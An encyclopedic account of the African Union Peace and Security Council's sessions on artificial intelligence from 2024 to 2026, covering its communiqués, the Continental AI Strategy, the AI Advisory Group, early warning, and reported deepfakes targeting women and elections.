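# African Union Peace and Security Council sessions on artificial intelligence

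## The Council and its first session on AI, to June 2024

The Peace and Security Council is the African Union's standing organ for preventing, managing and resolving conflicts in Africa. It has fifteen member states, meets at the AU's headquarters in Addis Ababa, and issues its decisions as communiqués. The Council held its first session on artificial intelligence on 13 June 2024. It returned to the subject at ministerial level in March 2025 and April 2026, and other sessions touched on AI in connection with disinformation, violence against women and early warning of conflict. In these communiqués the Council mostly asks other bodies to act. It asks member states to pass laws and ratify treaties, and the AU Commission, the Union's executive secretariat, to produce studies, frameworks and common positions.

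### What the Council can decide

Heads of state adopted the Council's founding text, the African Union's *Protocol Relating to the Establishment of the Peace and Security Council*, in Durban in July 2002. The Council first met on 16 March 2004. The AU Assembly, made up of all the heads of state and government, elects ten members for two years and five for three, taking regional balance into account. Retiring members can run for immediate re-election. An early draft offered the option of five permanent seats, according to Amani Africa's *Hand Book 2022* (2023), a guide to the Council's procedure, but the states chose to elect all fifteen members. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto. If members cannot reach consensus, they can decide substantive matters by a two-thirds majority of those voting. As of the *Hand Book 2022*, the Council had never taken a decision by vote.

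The chair rotates every calendar month in alphabetical order of country names. The chair draws up the provisional agenda from proposals by member states and the Commission's chairperson, and no member state may oppose the inclusion of an item. A new subject can therefore reach the Council quickly, but it is harder to keep on the agenda. Amani Africa found that chairs increasingly favoured items of interest to their own countries, and that the Council's work tended to be divided by month, which left the next chair little room to continue a subject.

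The members' ambassadors to the AU hold most of the meetings and must meet at least twice a month. Ministers and heads of state must each meet at least once a year. Of the 1,056 meetings that Amani Africa counted between March 2004 and December 2021, ambassadors held 994, ministers 37 and heads of state 25. A ministerial session is therefore a sign that the month's chair considers the subject important, although it may also mean that ministers were already in town for a summit.

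Article 7 of the Protocol lists the Council's powers. The Council can authorise peace support missions and impose sanctions after an unconstitutional change of government, such as a coup. It can recommend that the Assembly intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. It also promotes arms control treaties and tracks how far member states respect human rights and international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting. The 2002 text does not mention AI. The closest provision is the last on the list, which lets the Council decide on any other issue with implications for peace, security and stability on the continent. In its AI communiqué, the Council cited Article 7 without specifying a paragraph.

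Under Article 7(3), member states agree to accept and implement the Council's decisions. Amani Africa therefore describes a communiqué as legally binding and compares it to a UN Security Council resolution. A press statement, the Council's other usual form of outcome, conveys a shared political view and is rarely binding. But even a communiqué can impose few obligations. A government that ignores a step the Council merely "encourages" has not clearly breached a decision, and Article 7 provides for sanctions only after unconstitutional changes of government. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, examined 126 Council statements from a two-year period for an older edition of its *Peace and Security Council Report* and found the word "decides" in only 34.

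The Commission is responsible for carrying out the Council's requests. Article 10 of the Protocol requires the Commission's chairperson to ensure that Council decisions are implemented and followed up, and to prepare the reports the Council needs. The commissioner for peace and security assists the chairperson, who has to rely on the Commission's existing staff and resources, and new requests come with no budget.

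The Council's record of follow-up is poor, as far as anyone can measure it. *A crisis of non-implementation of PSC decisions*, published by the Institute for Security Studies in 2023, reported that the Council had made thousands of decisions over two decades, with no reliable data on how many had led to action. For example, the Council decided in March 2009 to set up a sanctions committee, whose inaugural meeting was scheduled for 12 June 2024, the day before the AI session. The institute traced the problem partly to drafting. At the UN Security Council, a member state usually writes the draft and lobbies for it, whereas the AU Council leaves most drafting to a small secretariat, so a text may reach adoption without any government having worked for it. Many decisions also lack money or a named body to carry them out. Those with both a responsible body and a date tend to get priority.

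Tracking has improved somewhat since then. The African Union's *Implementation Matrix of the Communique PSC/PR/COMM.1295 (2025)*, for an August 2025 session on governance and human rights, has a row for each task and columns for who should do it, the resources, the deadline and the progress made.

### How outsiders follow the Council

Most Council sessions are closed. The Council generally reserves open sessions for themes rather than particular conflicts, and seldom holds more than two a month. Even an open session ends with a closed part, in which members agree on the main points of the outcome. The secretariat then drafts the text and circulates it to members, who have 24 hours to object under the "silence procedure". A substantive objection should restart the 24 hours, though Amani Africa noted that this does not always happen in practice. The official summary does not attribute views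 to individual states, so the public has no way of knowing which government asked for a paragraph or had one removed.

The communiqué becomes public once the month's chair has certified it, but no rule sets a deadline for its release. In August 2025 the average wait was ten days, according to Amani Africa's *August Monthly Digest 2025* (2025).

Amani Africa, a research and training organisation in Addis Ababa, is the main outside source on these meetings. Its statement of purpose, *Excellence in the service of Africa's peace*, describes it as an independent pan-African think tank specialising in the Council. Its founding director, Solomon Dersso, is a legal scholar who chaired the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights from 2019 to 2021. Amani Africa's *Solomon Dersso* records that he earlier ran the Institute for Security Studies' programme of reports on the Council. Amani Africa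 publishes two regular series. "Insights on the PSC" appears shortly before a session and gives the expected speakers, the Council's earlier decisions on the subject and the likely outcome. The Monthly Digest comes afterwards and covers what the Council discussed and adopted, as well as changes to the programme.

These reports are good evidence of what was on the agenda and whether the Council returned to an earlier request, but weaker evidence of why a text came out as it did, since Amani Africa has no record of who said what either. In the forecasts in its Insights series, a line about what the Council "may" request is often a recommendation as well as a prediction. Amani Africa is also not wholly outside the process. In *The African Union Peace and Security Council Handbook* (2024), it thanks the Council's monthly chairs and secretariat for their support. The Swiss government paid for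 the 2022 edition, and one of Amani Africa's staff has briefed the Council on technology. Much of Amani Africa's information comes from this closeness. It still criticises the Council, writing in one heading of *The African Union Peace and Security Council at 20* that lack of follow-up to decisions "is undermining its credibility".

### From cyber security to AI, 2014 to January 2024

The Council came to AI through cyber security. In June 2014 the AU Assembly, meeting in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention. The treaty did not enter into force until 8 June 2023, and it binds only the states that have ratified it, which is why Council texts repeatedly appeal to states to sign and ratify it.

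The 1097th session, chaired by The Gambia on 4 August 2022, dealt with "emerging technologies and new media" and their effect on democratic governance, peace and security. Amani Africa's *Emerging technologies and new media* (2022) described the theme as relatively new for the Council. In the AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1097th meeting of the PSC* (2022), members welcomed technology's help with mediation, election monitoring and early warning, but worried about cyber-attacks, fake news, extremist propaganda and the power of large technology companies. They also listed surveillance, repression and censorship among the abuses that the Commission should address. The phrase "artificial intelligence" occurs only once in the communiqué, in the job title of Thompson Chengeta of the University of Pretoria, who spoke at the session. Bitania Tadesse, Amani Africa's director of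 programmes, also spoke.

In paragraph 8, the Council asked the Commission to carry out a comprehensive study of these technologies, with policy options, and to report back. It set no date and qualified the request with "based on available resources". Nearly two years later, Amani Africa reminded the Council of this request, and in June 2024 the Council again asked for a comprehensive study, this time on AI. Neither text refers to a finished study, so the Commission had probably not delivered one.

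Parallel work on international law in cyberspace went much better. On 9 November 2022 the Council spoke of an "urgent need" for a Common African Position on the subject, according to a progress report (African Union, 2023). A Common African Position is a policy text that AU states agree on so that they can take the same position in international negotiations. Mohamed Helal, special rapporteur of the AU Commission on International Law (a separate AU body of legal experts), drafted the text on cyberspace. His account, *The Common African Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (EJIL: Talk!), shows how much effort such a document takes.

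Canada paid for three-part training, held online, in Addis Ababa and in New York, for more than 200 diplomats, officials and lawyers. Helal submitted a first version in May 2023 and circulated a second to member states on 26 June. In August, the AU Peace and Security Council set up a working group of experts, open to all member states, in *PSC/PR/COMM.1171 (2023)*. Helal reports that the group had until December to finish. Germany and the United Kingdom helped to pay for its meeting in Tunis at the end of November, where states agreed on all but a few paragraphs. The states settled the rest on 9 January 2024.

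The Council adopted the position at its 1196th session on 29 January 2024, under Ghana's chairmanship, less than fifteen months after first calling for one. In its *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1196 (2024)*, the Council affirmed that international law applies in cyberspace, including the rules on sovereignty, the use of force and armed conflict, and condemned a recent "massive" attack on the Commission's computer systems. Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024) suggested that such attacks, which in 2023 also hit Kenyan government data and Nigerian election infrastructure, had made the danger clear. The AU summit approved the position in February.

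Helal concedes that the politics were favourable. African states are neither the main targets nor leading perpetrators of hostile cyber operations, so their interests largely coincided. The work still needed a named drafter, a date and foreign funding.

### The session of 13 June 2024

Uganda chaired the Council in June 2024. The AI session was part of the commemoration of the Council's twentieth anniversary and the only open session planned for the month, according to Amani Africa's *Provisional Program of Work for the Month of June 2024* (2024). A revised programme moved the session from 11 to 13 June. The UN Security Council had held its first formal meeting on AI eleven months earlier.

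Uganda's ambassador, Rebecca Amuge Otengo, opened the meeting. Two AU commissioners followed, Bankole Adeoye for political affairs, peace and security and Amani Abou-Zeid for infrastructure and energy, whose department handles digital policy. The outside speakers were:

- Ahmed Abdel Latif, head of the Cairo International Center for Conflict Resolution, Peacekeeping and Peacebuilding and co-chair of NeTT4Peace, a network of African research centres that works with the AU;
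- Bernardo Mariano Joaquim Junior, the UN's chief information and communications technology officer;
- Samson Itodo of the civic organisation YIAGA Africa;
- Kennedy Javuru of the Greater London Authority.

According to allAfrica, Abdel Latif argued that AI could help predict conflicts and monitor peace agreements, warned that it could spread false information and hostile rhetoric, and offered the network's help with in-depth studies. New Vision's *Ugandan appointed to AU artificial intelligence advisory group* reported that Itodo and Javuru later joined the expert group that the Council requested that day. Member states also made statements, but the communiqué does not identify which state said what.

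### What the Council asked for

The AU Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué PSC/PR/COMM.1214 (2024)* has eleven numbered paragraphs. In paragraph 1, the Council commended the Commission for its work on AI, including the Continental AI Strategy then in preparation. In paragraph 2, it stressed the importance of dialogue among member states, regional organisations, companies, think tanks and the UN.

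Paragraphs 3 to 6 address member states in soft language. They set no dates and do not require governments to report on what they have done. The Council appealed to states outside the Malabo Convention to sign, ratify and write it into domestic law "urgently". It encouraged all member states to work with the private sector, to develop national and regional AI strategies in line with AU principles, and to set up rules and institutions for responsible AI that respect their obligations under humanitarian and human rights law. It also encouraged them, together with the Commission, to press for equal access to AI products and services for developing countries, and urged them to ensure that AI is used ethically and in keeping with international law. According to *Looking into the future* (2024), the brief Amani Africa published the day before the session, at least seven African countries had national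 AI programmes: Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius, Rwanda, Senegal and Tunisia.

The tasks for AU bodies are firmer and far more numerous. Paragraph 7 assigns one to the special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace, the post Helal held when drafting the earlier position. The rest go to the Commission.

| Paragraph | Task | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Prepare a Common African Position on the rules of international humanitarian law that govern AI in armed conflict | None |
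| 8(i) | Study the impact of AI on peace, security, stability, democracy and development, and report to the Council | "As soon as possible" |
| 8(ii) | Bring AI into all peace processes, including mediation, reconciliation and reconstruction | None |
| 8(iii) | Develop frameworks to oversee the responsible integration of AI in military operations | None |
| 8(iv) | Step up the fight against misinformation and disinformation with AI tools, and address the risks of AI-generated falsehoods | None |
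| 8(v) | Strengthen cyber security with AI technologies | None |
| 8(vi) | Promote AI-driven early warning systems that detect signs of conflict | None |
| 8(vii) | Encourage AI-driven education and business opportunities for young people and women | None |
| 8(viii) | Foster cross-border governance and harmonised rules | None |
| 8(ix) | Provide guidance on data protection and transparency | None |
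| 9 | Establish an Advisory Group on AI, peace, security and governance, and propose options for governing AI on the continent, including its military use | Report every six months |
| 10 | Develop a Common African Position on AI and its impact on peace, security, democracy and development | "Expeditiously" |

Only paragraph 9 sets a fixed interval. Counted from the session, the first report was due in mid-December 2024, though the wording leaves open whether the clock started then or when the group was formed. The paragraph makes the Commission responsible for reporting, with its department for political affairs, peace and security in the lead, alongside the department for infrastructure and energy. By the Institute for Security Studies' reasoning about which requests get carried out, this one had the best prospects of the twelve. Paragraph 10 has an implied deadline, because the Council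 tied it to the UN Summit of the Future in September 2024, for which it also wanted a Global Compact on AI. A common position would have had to be ready in about three months to be in time for the summit, whereas the one on cyberspace took almost fifteen.

The Council called for two separate common positions, a legal text about war modelled on the cyberspace position (paragraph 7) and a broad political text (paragraph 10). The legal text had a named drafter and a recent precedent, but the Council gave it no deadline or working group. The communiqué provides no money for any of its measures.

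The communiqué mentions military use in the legal position, the frameworks in paragraph 8(iii) and the governance options in paragraph 9, but the Council did not say how the three should relate to each other. In paragraph 8(iii), it assumed that armed forces would adopt AI and asked for oversight of how they do so. It proposed no prohibition, and the communiqué does not contain the word "weapon". The communiqué does not mention surveillance either, although the Council had named it as an abuse in 2022 and Amani Africa had warned the day before that governments could use AI to suppress dissent. The general references to human rights law cover such uses only by implication.

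### The communiqué beside Amani Africa's brief

Amani Africa had argued that nobody had comprehensive data on how widely AI was already used in African politics and security, though there were reports of AI-made voices and images impersonating politicians in Nigeria's elections and in Sudan's civil war. Amani Africa suggested that the Commission form a team of African experts to gather the evidence and advise on a response. The Council took up both tasks but split them, assigning the study to the Commission in paragraph 8(i) and the advice to an Advisory Group in paragraph 9. The appeal on the Malabo Convention was also as Amani Africa had expected.

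Paragraph 8(ix) matches one of Amani Africa's suggestions almost word for word. Amani Africa wrote that the Council might ask the Commission to "avail relevant guidance on data protection and transparency" in the adoption and use of AI. The main difference is that the paragraph has "provide" instead of "avail". The drafters may have copied the brief, but both texts could also draw on the same document, since the secretariat normally circulates a concept note before a session and Amani Africa talks regularly to the people who write these papers.

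The Council also went well beyond Amani Africa's brief. The brief called military applications perhaps the most worrying side of the subject, but its list of expected outcomes did not include a common position on humanitarian law, frameworks for military AI or a global compact.

The communiqué left out Amani Africa's most concrete proposal, which was for the Commission to build a system for tracking risks from the use of AI by governments and armed groups. This would have been part of the Continental Early Warning System, which Article 12 of the Protocol set up to collect and analyse information on emerging conflicts, with a situation room at AU headquarters and monitoring units in the regions. Paragraph 8(vi) also links AI to early warning, but as a tool to help analysts spot a coming conflict, whereas Amani Africa wanted analysts to monitor AI itself as a possible cause of one. The only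 regular reporting on AI that the Council had arranged was the Commission's six-monthly report under paragraph 9.

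## The Continental AI Strategy and the first ministerial session, July 2024 to December 2025

Five weeks after the Peace and Security Council's first AI session, the African Union adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), which covers all sectors. The Commission's department for infrastructure and energy led the drafting, rather than the Peace and Security Council. The AU Executive Council, which represents all 55 member states, adopted the text at a session in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024.

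Work on the strategy began in 2019, when the AU's technical committee on communication and ICT met in Sharm El Sheikh, Egypt, and asked member states to form a working group on AI. The group's tasks included studying "a common African stance on AI", five years before the Peace and Security Council took up the idea. In November 2023 the committee approved a conceptual framework. The Executive Council endorsed it and told the Commission to speed up work on a full strategy. The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 and wrote the text with technical support from UNESCO.

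The strategy runs from 2025 to 2030. The first phase, in 2025 and 2026, is for setting up institutions, writing national strategies and raising money. A review follows in 2027, and the core projects start only in 2028. The section on resources gives no sum, and member states are ultimately responsible for carrying out the strategy. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, expected the strategy to guide countries as they write their own AI rules. When the AU adopted it, six countries had a stand-alone national strategy: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal.

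### Peace and security in the strategy

The strategy includes peace and security among its principles and objectives, but its chapters on priority sectors cover only agriculture, health, education and climate change. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, also found that the strategy acknowledges risks to peace and security but focuses mainly on innovation, governance and the benefits of AI. The strategy's acknowledgements list one official from the department for political affairs, peace and security, which handles most of the Council's requests on AI.

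The Continental AI Strategy's main passage on security is about two pages long. It divides the threats from generative AI into digital risks such as cyber-attacks and fraud, risks to political systems from synthetic media, and physical risks as the technology enters critical infrastructure and military equipment. This list comes from a British government paper. The passage includes illegal surveillance, which the Council had left out of its communiqué the month before.

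The Continental AI Strategy covers military risks in two short paragraphs. It mentions the "broader weaponisation of AI" and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It describes in more detail how an AI system could wrongly predict a conflict and lead a government to raise its military readiness. A rival would then respond in kind, giving each side more reason to feel threatened. The strategy also notes that African states take little part in international negotiations on these subjects. It recommends research, raising awareness and a larger African role in those talks, but proposes no rules for armed forces. The Council had gone further in June 2024, when it asked for frameworks to oversee military AI.

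The strategy relies mostly on education to counter disinformation. It recommends national policies on media and information literacy, with teaching in schools and training for officials. It also recommends a legal framework to regulate digital platforms, but all four specific actions that follow concern literacy.

The drafters make three proposals for institutions dealing with security:

- an expert group to assess AI's impact on peace and security and to strengthen Africa's part in global governance;
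- a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, to analyse risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure;
- an annual conference on AI safety and security.

### The white paper and the fear of duplication

The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has its own White Paper on AI, with an accompanying roadmap. According to Amani Africa's brief for the ministerial session, *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025), neither document has a separate section on peace and security. They promote AI for governance, security and conflict prevention, largely through examples of good practice. The White Paper therefore overlaps with the strategy on how to govern AI and adds little on military use.

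Three AUDA-NEPAD staff members contributed to the strategy, according to its acknowledgements. Yet the only work from the agency in the strategy's list of earlier regional initiatives is a 2021 report on AI and development, not the White Paper.

Amani Africa wrote in March 2025 that there were "already concerns about coherence and alignment" between the two documents, but did not say who had raised them. It wanted the Common African Position to build on both. The concern is understandable, because a government drafting an AI law could receive advice from two AU bodies, which could also seek money from the same donors.

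The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights had also committed in 2021 to a study of AI and human rights, which was still under way in March 2025, and ministers had adopted an African Digital Compact. The strategy proposes an advisory board on AI, an independent ethics board and a high-level coordination mechanism in addition to the expert group. The Council's own Advisory Group could easily have become another separate panel. Amani Africa argued that it had to be the same body as the strategy's expert group, and their tasks are similar enough for that to make sense.

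### The Advisory Group

The Council requested the Advisory Group in June 2024. Some reports, including The Eastleigh Voice's *AU calls for stronger AI regulations to tackle terrorism and political instability*, incorrectly date its establishment to that month. The department for political affairs, peace and security issued the terms of reference in February 2025, and the group first met on 6 March 2025, almost nine months after the request and two weeks before ministers were due to discuss AI.

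TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* gave the number of members as nine and their term as four years. According to Amani Africa, the first meeting brought together:

- experts from Africa's five regions;
- the Commission's departments for political affairs, peace and security and for infrastructure and energy;
- the UN Office of Information and Communications Technology;
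- the co-chair of NeTT4Peace, the think tank network.

One expert from each of the five regions and one representative of each of the four institutions would make nine. If the Commission composed the group this way, the two departments that receive its advice are also represented in it.

The African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI* lists the group's tasks as supporting the use of AI in peacebuilding, democratic processes, cyber security and early warning, and advising on ethical military use, misinformation and inclusive development. The Commission can renew the four-year term. The Council's secretariat also serves as the group's secretariat, which gives the experts direct contact with the Council but adds work for a small office that already drafts most of the Council's decisions.

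The group has to report every six months, so its first report was due in early September 2025, counting from its first meeting. Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reviewed progress up to April 2026, mentions the group's creation and a meeting in Nairobi in December 2025, but no report to the Council. In Nairobi the members discussed AI trends and risks and their plans, including how to develop the Common African Position, which the Council had originally wanted in time for a UN summit in September 2024.

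### The ministerial session of 20 March 2025

Morocco chaired the Council in March 2025, standing in for The Gambia. A revision to the month's programme added a session on AI, the 1267th, which was the only one that month at ministerial level, according to Amani Africa's digest for March 2025. Foreign minister Nasser Bourita presided by videoconference. Morocco's Ministry of Foreign Affairs quoted him as saying that eight of the Council's fifteen members took part, and that this was the first AU ministerial meeting devoted to AI. He linked the meeting to the Moroccan king's vision of Africa's place in the field.

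The main speech came from Mahamoud Ali Youssouf, the chairperson of the AU Commission. Youssouf (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance in Africa*, made the case for AI in several areas, including:

- **Early warning.** Software can search social media, satellite images and economic data for rising tension, hate speech or extremist mobilisation, so that authorities can step in before violence starts. Other tools forecast where conflict is likely.
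- **Mediation.** AI can map the interests and grievances of the parties to a conflict and help mediators choose workable solutions.
- **Counter-terrorism.** Surveillance tools can follow the movements of armed groups and spot signs of radicalisation online. Financial analysis can pick out suspicious payments, including those in digital currencies.

Youssouf also argued that AI could help curb disinformation and hate speech, track public spending, reduce corruption and detect election fraud. He spoke of many of these tools as though they were already in use, but he named no African system and gave no figures on how well any of them worked. He presented conflict forecasting purely as a benefit and did not mention the danger of false predictions, which the Continental AI Strategy had described eight months earlier.

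He warned about terrorist groups, cybercriminals and other non-state actors. He said that extremists were already using AI, that deepfake videos could spread propaganda or impersonate politicians, and that unchecked AI would worsen existing threats through disinformation, cyber-attacks and "even autonomous weapons". The available evidence of terrorist use in the region was more limited than his remarks suggest. GNET found limited data, and its example was Islamic State West Africa Province using AI to edit videos and written messages.

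Youssouf said much less about misuse by governments. He mentioned privacy violations and biased decisions as risks of unregulated AI, but listed surveillance among the benefits. The day before, Amani Africa had suggested that the Council might call for AU-wide AI ethics rules to prevent mass surveillance.

Youssouf ended by suggesting that member states write strong AI regulations, build up AI for counter-terrorism, cooperate more closely, invest in skills and monitor AI's effects on society. He wanted the Advisory Group to give technical support, above all on regulation. Mamadou Tangara, the Gambian foreign minister, also called for regulation to prevent misuse, particularly in the security and military fields, according to *The Gambia Calls for Responsible AI Governance in Africa* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of The Gambia, 2025).

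### What the Council decided

This account of the decisions relies on Amani Africa's March digest, which summarises the communiqué, PSC/MIN/COMM.1267 (2025), and quotes parts of it. The Council welcomed the creation of the Advisory Group and repeated its request for a Common African Position on AI, with regular updates from the Commission. It also proposed new instruments and institutions, many of which resemble proposals in the Continental AI Strategy.

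| Proposed in March 2025 | Purpose | Closest proposal in the 2024 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| African Charter on AI | Guide responsible use, with a section on peace and security | Ethics guidelines adapted to Africa |
| AU Watch Centre or similar mechanism | Follow AI developments and assess their effect on peace and security | Expert group on AI, peace and security |
| African Fund for AI | Support infrastructure and start-ups | Regional fund for responsible AI |
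| African AI Centre of Excellence | Assess threats and develop skills | Centre of excellence on AI safety and security |
| Pan-African Academy for AI | Build African expertise | Training programmes for AU bodies and member states |
| Network of national AI centres | Unify national efforts | Cooperation between regional centres of excellence |
| Annual conclave | Strengthen Africa's position in global AI governance | Annual conference on AI safety and security |
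| African forum on AI | Share practices for peace, security and governance | Policy dialogues and sub-regional forums |

The charter was the most ambitious of these. The Council also wanted an African regulatory framework that fits international standards. Amani Africa's summary does not explain how the framework, the charter and the common position would differ or which should come first.

In June 2024, Amani Africa had proposed tracking the risks of AI itself within the Continental Early Warning System, but the Council left this out. The Watch Centre comes close to that proposal, though the Council suggested it as a separate centre that would regularly inform member states, regional bodies and the AU.

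The Council encouraged governments to set up national AI centres. Morocco already had one linked to Mohammed VI Polytechnic University, and UNESCO had recognised the centre in November 2023. The network may have been Morocco's idea, but the Council does not attribute views, so this cannot be confirmed.

The Council also proposed using AI in peacekeeping to decide where to send troops and resources, and asked the Commission for AI training programmes. It called for more African seats on global bodies that regulate AI. It again asked member states to ratify the Malabo Convention, pass laws on AI in peace and security, adopt national strategies and invest.

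Amani Africa listed seven decisions that needed follow-up. They include the Watch Centre, the charter and the fund, but not the centre of excellence, the academy, the network or the annual conclave. The Council had stressed the "imperative" of a centre of excellence and an academy, which is weaker than an instruction to the Commission. The digest gives no deadline for any of the seven.

### Amani Africa's criticism

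The first of Amani Africa's two main objections was that the Council had failed to acknowledge existing work by AU bodies, including the Continental AI Strategy, the Digital Compact, the White Paper and the human rights study. Amani Africa singled out the fund, whose relationship to the AU's existing economic and digital strategies was unclear.

The overlap between the two sets of proposals supports this. The Council asked for a fund, a centre of excellence and an annual meeting without linking them to the versions that the Executive Council had adopted eight months before. As slight evidence to the contrary, the Council encouraged states to align their national strategies with "the continental framework for AI regulation", in Amani Africa's paraphrase. That could refer to the Continental AI Strategy, but it could equally mean the framework that the Council still wanted the AU to develop.

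The omission looks more like poor coordination than a rejection of the strategy. The Council had recognised the drafting work in June 2024, and it took note of the finished text in its *Communiqué* (2026). Youssouf did not mention the strategy in his speech either. Amani Africa had expected a presentation from Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, whose department was responsible for the strategy. The digest does not list her among the speakers, so the ministers may have heard nothing about the strategy from the people who drafted it.

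Amani Africa's second objection was that the Council had not followed up its own decisions. The communiqué did not mention three requests from June 2024: the comprehensive study, the frameworks for military AI, and the options for governing AI, with a report every six months. Amani Africa expected the omission to cause problems because the Council had given no sign that it had changed its policy. Commission officials would not know whether the Council still wanted the study.

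The lapse was partial, since the Council did return to the Advisory Group and the Common African Position. But the 2024 communiqué had covered the governance options and the six-monthly report in the same paragraph as the group, and in March 2025 the Council asked only for regular updates.

The loss of the military frameworks matters most. According to Amani Africa, in March 2025 the Council drew attention to military AI mainly as something that non-state actors might misuse. The summary also does not mention the separate common position on humanitarian law that the Council had requested from its special rapporteur.

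Amani Africa also thought the Council had paid too little attention to the wide differences between member states in digital infrastructure, technical capacity and data rules. Morocco, for instance, could join a network of national centres much more easily than a state with unreliable electricity and few specialists could.

Amani Africa's accounts conflict on whether the session addressed the use of AI for preventive diplomacy. According to the 2025 digest, the Council did not explore AI for preventive diplomacy and mediation, although Youssouf had just recommended it. The April 2026 brief, however, lists preventive diplomacy among the areas in which the same session proposed using AI. The digest is probably more reliable because Amani Africa wrote it soon after the session and specifically noted the gap.

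### AI in early warning

The Council pursued early warning more steadily than any other use of AI. After its general request of June 2024, it called at its 1247th session, before the ministers met, for the Continental Early Warning System to be strengthened with AI, machine learning and predictive analytics (software that uses patterns in past data to estimate what may happen next). In March 2025 it asked the Commission to develop AI-based systems that member states, regional bodies and the AU could use to detect radicalisation, violence between communities and emerging conflicts.

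Amani Africa's brief for the ministerial session gave examples of such tools. In Mali, the Water, Peace and Security Partnership uses AI to predict conflicts over scarce water, which gives mediators time to act. The brief also cited South Africa's ShotSpotter technology, which detects gunfire, but this is a weaker model for the AU because it registers violence that has already begun.

Better detection also helps only if warnings reach someone who can act on them. On 11 March 2025, nine days before the AI session, the Council asked the Commission to give more frequent early warning analysis to the Panel of the Wise, the AU's group of senior mediators, and to work through possible scenarios with it. Amani Africa's summary of the 11 March session does not mention AI.

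In November 2025, at a technical workshop in Kigali, Rwanda, to review the early warning system, the AU and Africa's regional organisations adopted a joint roadmap for bringing AI into their early warning work, according to Amani Africa's 2026 brief. The regional organisations' agreement was important because the continental system depends on their monitoring units for information. The brief mentions no budget or timetable for the roadmap, and no AI system already in operation.

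## Disinformation, hate speech, elections and online violence against women, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 AI also came up, directly or indirectly, in Council sessions on other subjects. Several of these sessions recur. The Council meets every April on hate crimes and genocide, and it considers reports on elections twice a year. Women, Peace and Security has been a standing item since March 2010. That agenda grew out of UN Security Council Resolution 1325 of 2000, which covers women's protection in conflict and their role in peace processes. A request on AI is more likely to come up again at a recurring session, whoever chairs the Council that month.

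### The reported deepfakes

In June 2024, when there was little evidence about AI-made falsehoods in African politics, the Council asked the Commission to use AI tools to fight disinformation. Amani Africa cited reported deepfakes in Nigeria and Sudan in its brief for that session, but did not say who the targets were, when the recordings appeared or who had reported them. The reports may well be true, but readers cannot tell from the brief whether the recordings were made with AI, how many people heard them or whether they affected the voting or the fighting.

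Amani Africa's *Women, Peace and Security* (2026), the brief for a March 2026 session on AI and violence against women, was more specific. It does not return to the Nigerian or Sudanese deepfakes, but cites these cases:

- **Ethiopia.** Deepfake pornography of a mayor drew 562,000 views.
- **Cameroon.** A set of 92 identical posts harassing Brenda Biya, the president's daughter, reached 8.9 million.
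- **Democratic Republic of the Congo.** Deepfakes and networks of automated accounts deepened ethnic divisions and undermined peacekeepers, according to a 2024 report by the UN University and the peacebuilding organisation Interpeace.
- **Ghana, Namibia and Kenya.** Election deepfakes targeted women politicians, according to a 2026 analysis by the online publication Binding Hook.

The Ethiopian case is the best documented, with an identifiable target and a count of views. Amani Africa adds that 90% believed the video was real, but does not say whose beliefs the underlying study measured. In the Cameroonian case, the same post was copied 92 times, which shows coordinated harassment but does not require AI. The brief gives no names or numbers for the other four countries. The cases are stronger evidence that deepfakes harm women in public life than that they cause violence.

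### Elections

At its 1327th session, on 26 January 2026, the Council considered the Commission chairperson's report on elections in the second half of 2025. None of the seventeen paragraphs in the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué of the 1327th Meeting Held On 26 January 2026* (2026) mentions AI, deepfakes, disinformation or digital platforms.

Three paragraphs come close to this subject. In paragraph 11, the Council condemned hate speech and inflammatory statements. In paragraph 14, it asked the Commission to strengthen early warning and to keep sending preventive diplomacy missions alongside election observers. In paragraph 15, it urged the media and civil society not to inflame disputes.

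The Commission's chairperson had raised both deepfakes and election fraud with ministers ten months earlier. The chairperson's report, which the Council adopted in January, may discuss AI in more detail, but the Council gave the Commission no task on AI. Observer missions therefore have no instruction from this session to look for AI-made content. Lack of money may be part of the reason, as the Council again appealed in the same communiqué for adequate funding for the Commission's electoral support unit, which helps member states and sends the observers.

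### Hate speech and early warning

The Council had been more active on hate speech. Its 1272nd session, on 2 April 2025, marked the 31st anniversary of the genocide against the Tutsi in Rwanda and came thirteen days after the first ministerial session on AI. In its press statement, the African Union Peace and Security Council (2025) asked the Commission to strengthen the cyber units in the Continental Early Warning System with advanced technology for the "automated detection of online disinformation campaigns", particularly ethnic or religious ones.

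The press statement does not use the term AI, but such a system would almost certainly need AI, because it would have to recognise the same false claim in different wordings and languages and pick out groups of accounts that act together. The Council did not define disinformation, specify which platforms and languages the units should cover, say who should check or receive the results, or set a deadline.

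The Council also stressed the need for a continental research centre on hate speech and genocide ideology that would regularly inform the AU and governments. It called for better data on hate crimes and encouraged states to work with digital platforms, the media and civil society against content that incites violence.

The Council returned to the theme at its 1337th session, on 8 April 2026. The day before, Amani Africa's *Open Session on Hate Crimes and Fighting Genocide Ideology in Africa* (2026) warned about AI-generated disinformation and deepfakes and noted that many of the 2025 priorities remained unfinished. It suggested that the Council call for faster work on the early warning system's cyber capacity.

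The African Union Peace and Security Council (2026) did not take up this suggestion, and its press statement does not mention AI, deepfakes or the cyber units. The Council instead called for continental mechanisms to monitor and counter "denial narratives", including on online platforms, and to prevent the spread of hate speech. It encouraged member states to criminalise hate speech, genocide denial and incitement to violence. It also made a general request for early warning to detect signs that political tension could turn into mass atrocities. The statement mentioned the research centre again, still without giving a date.

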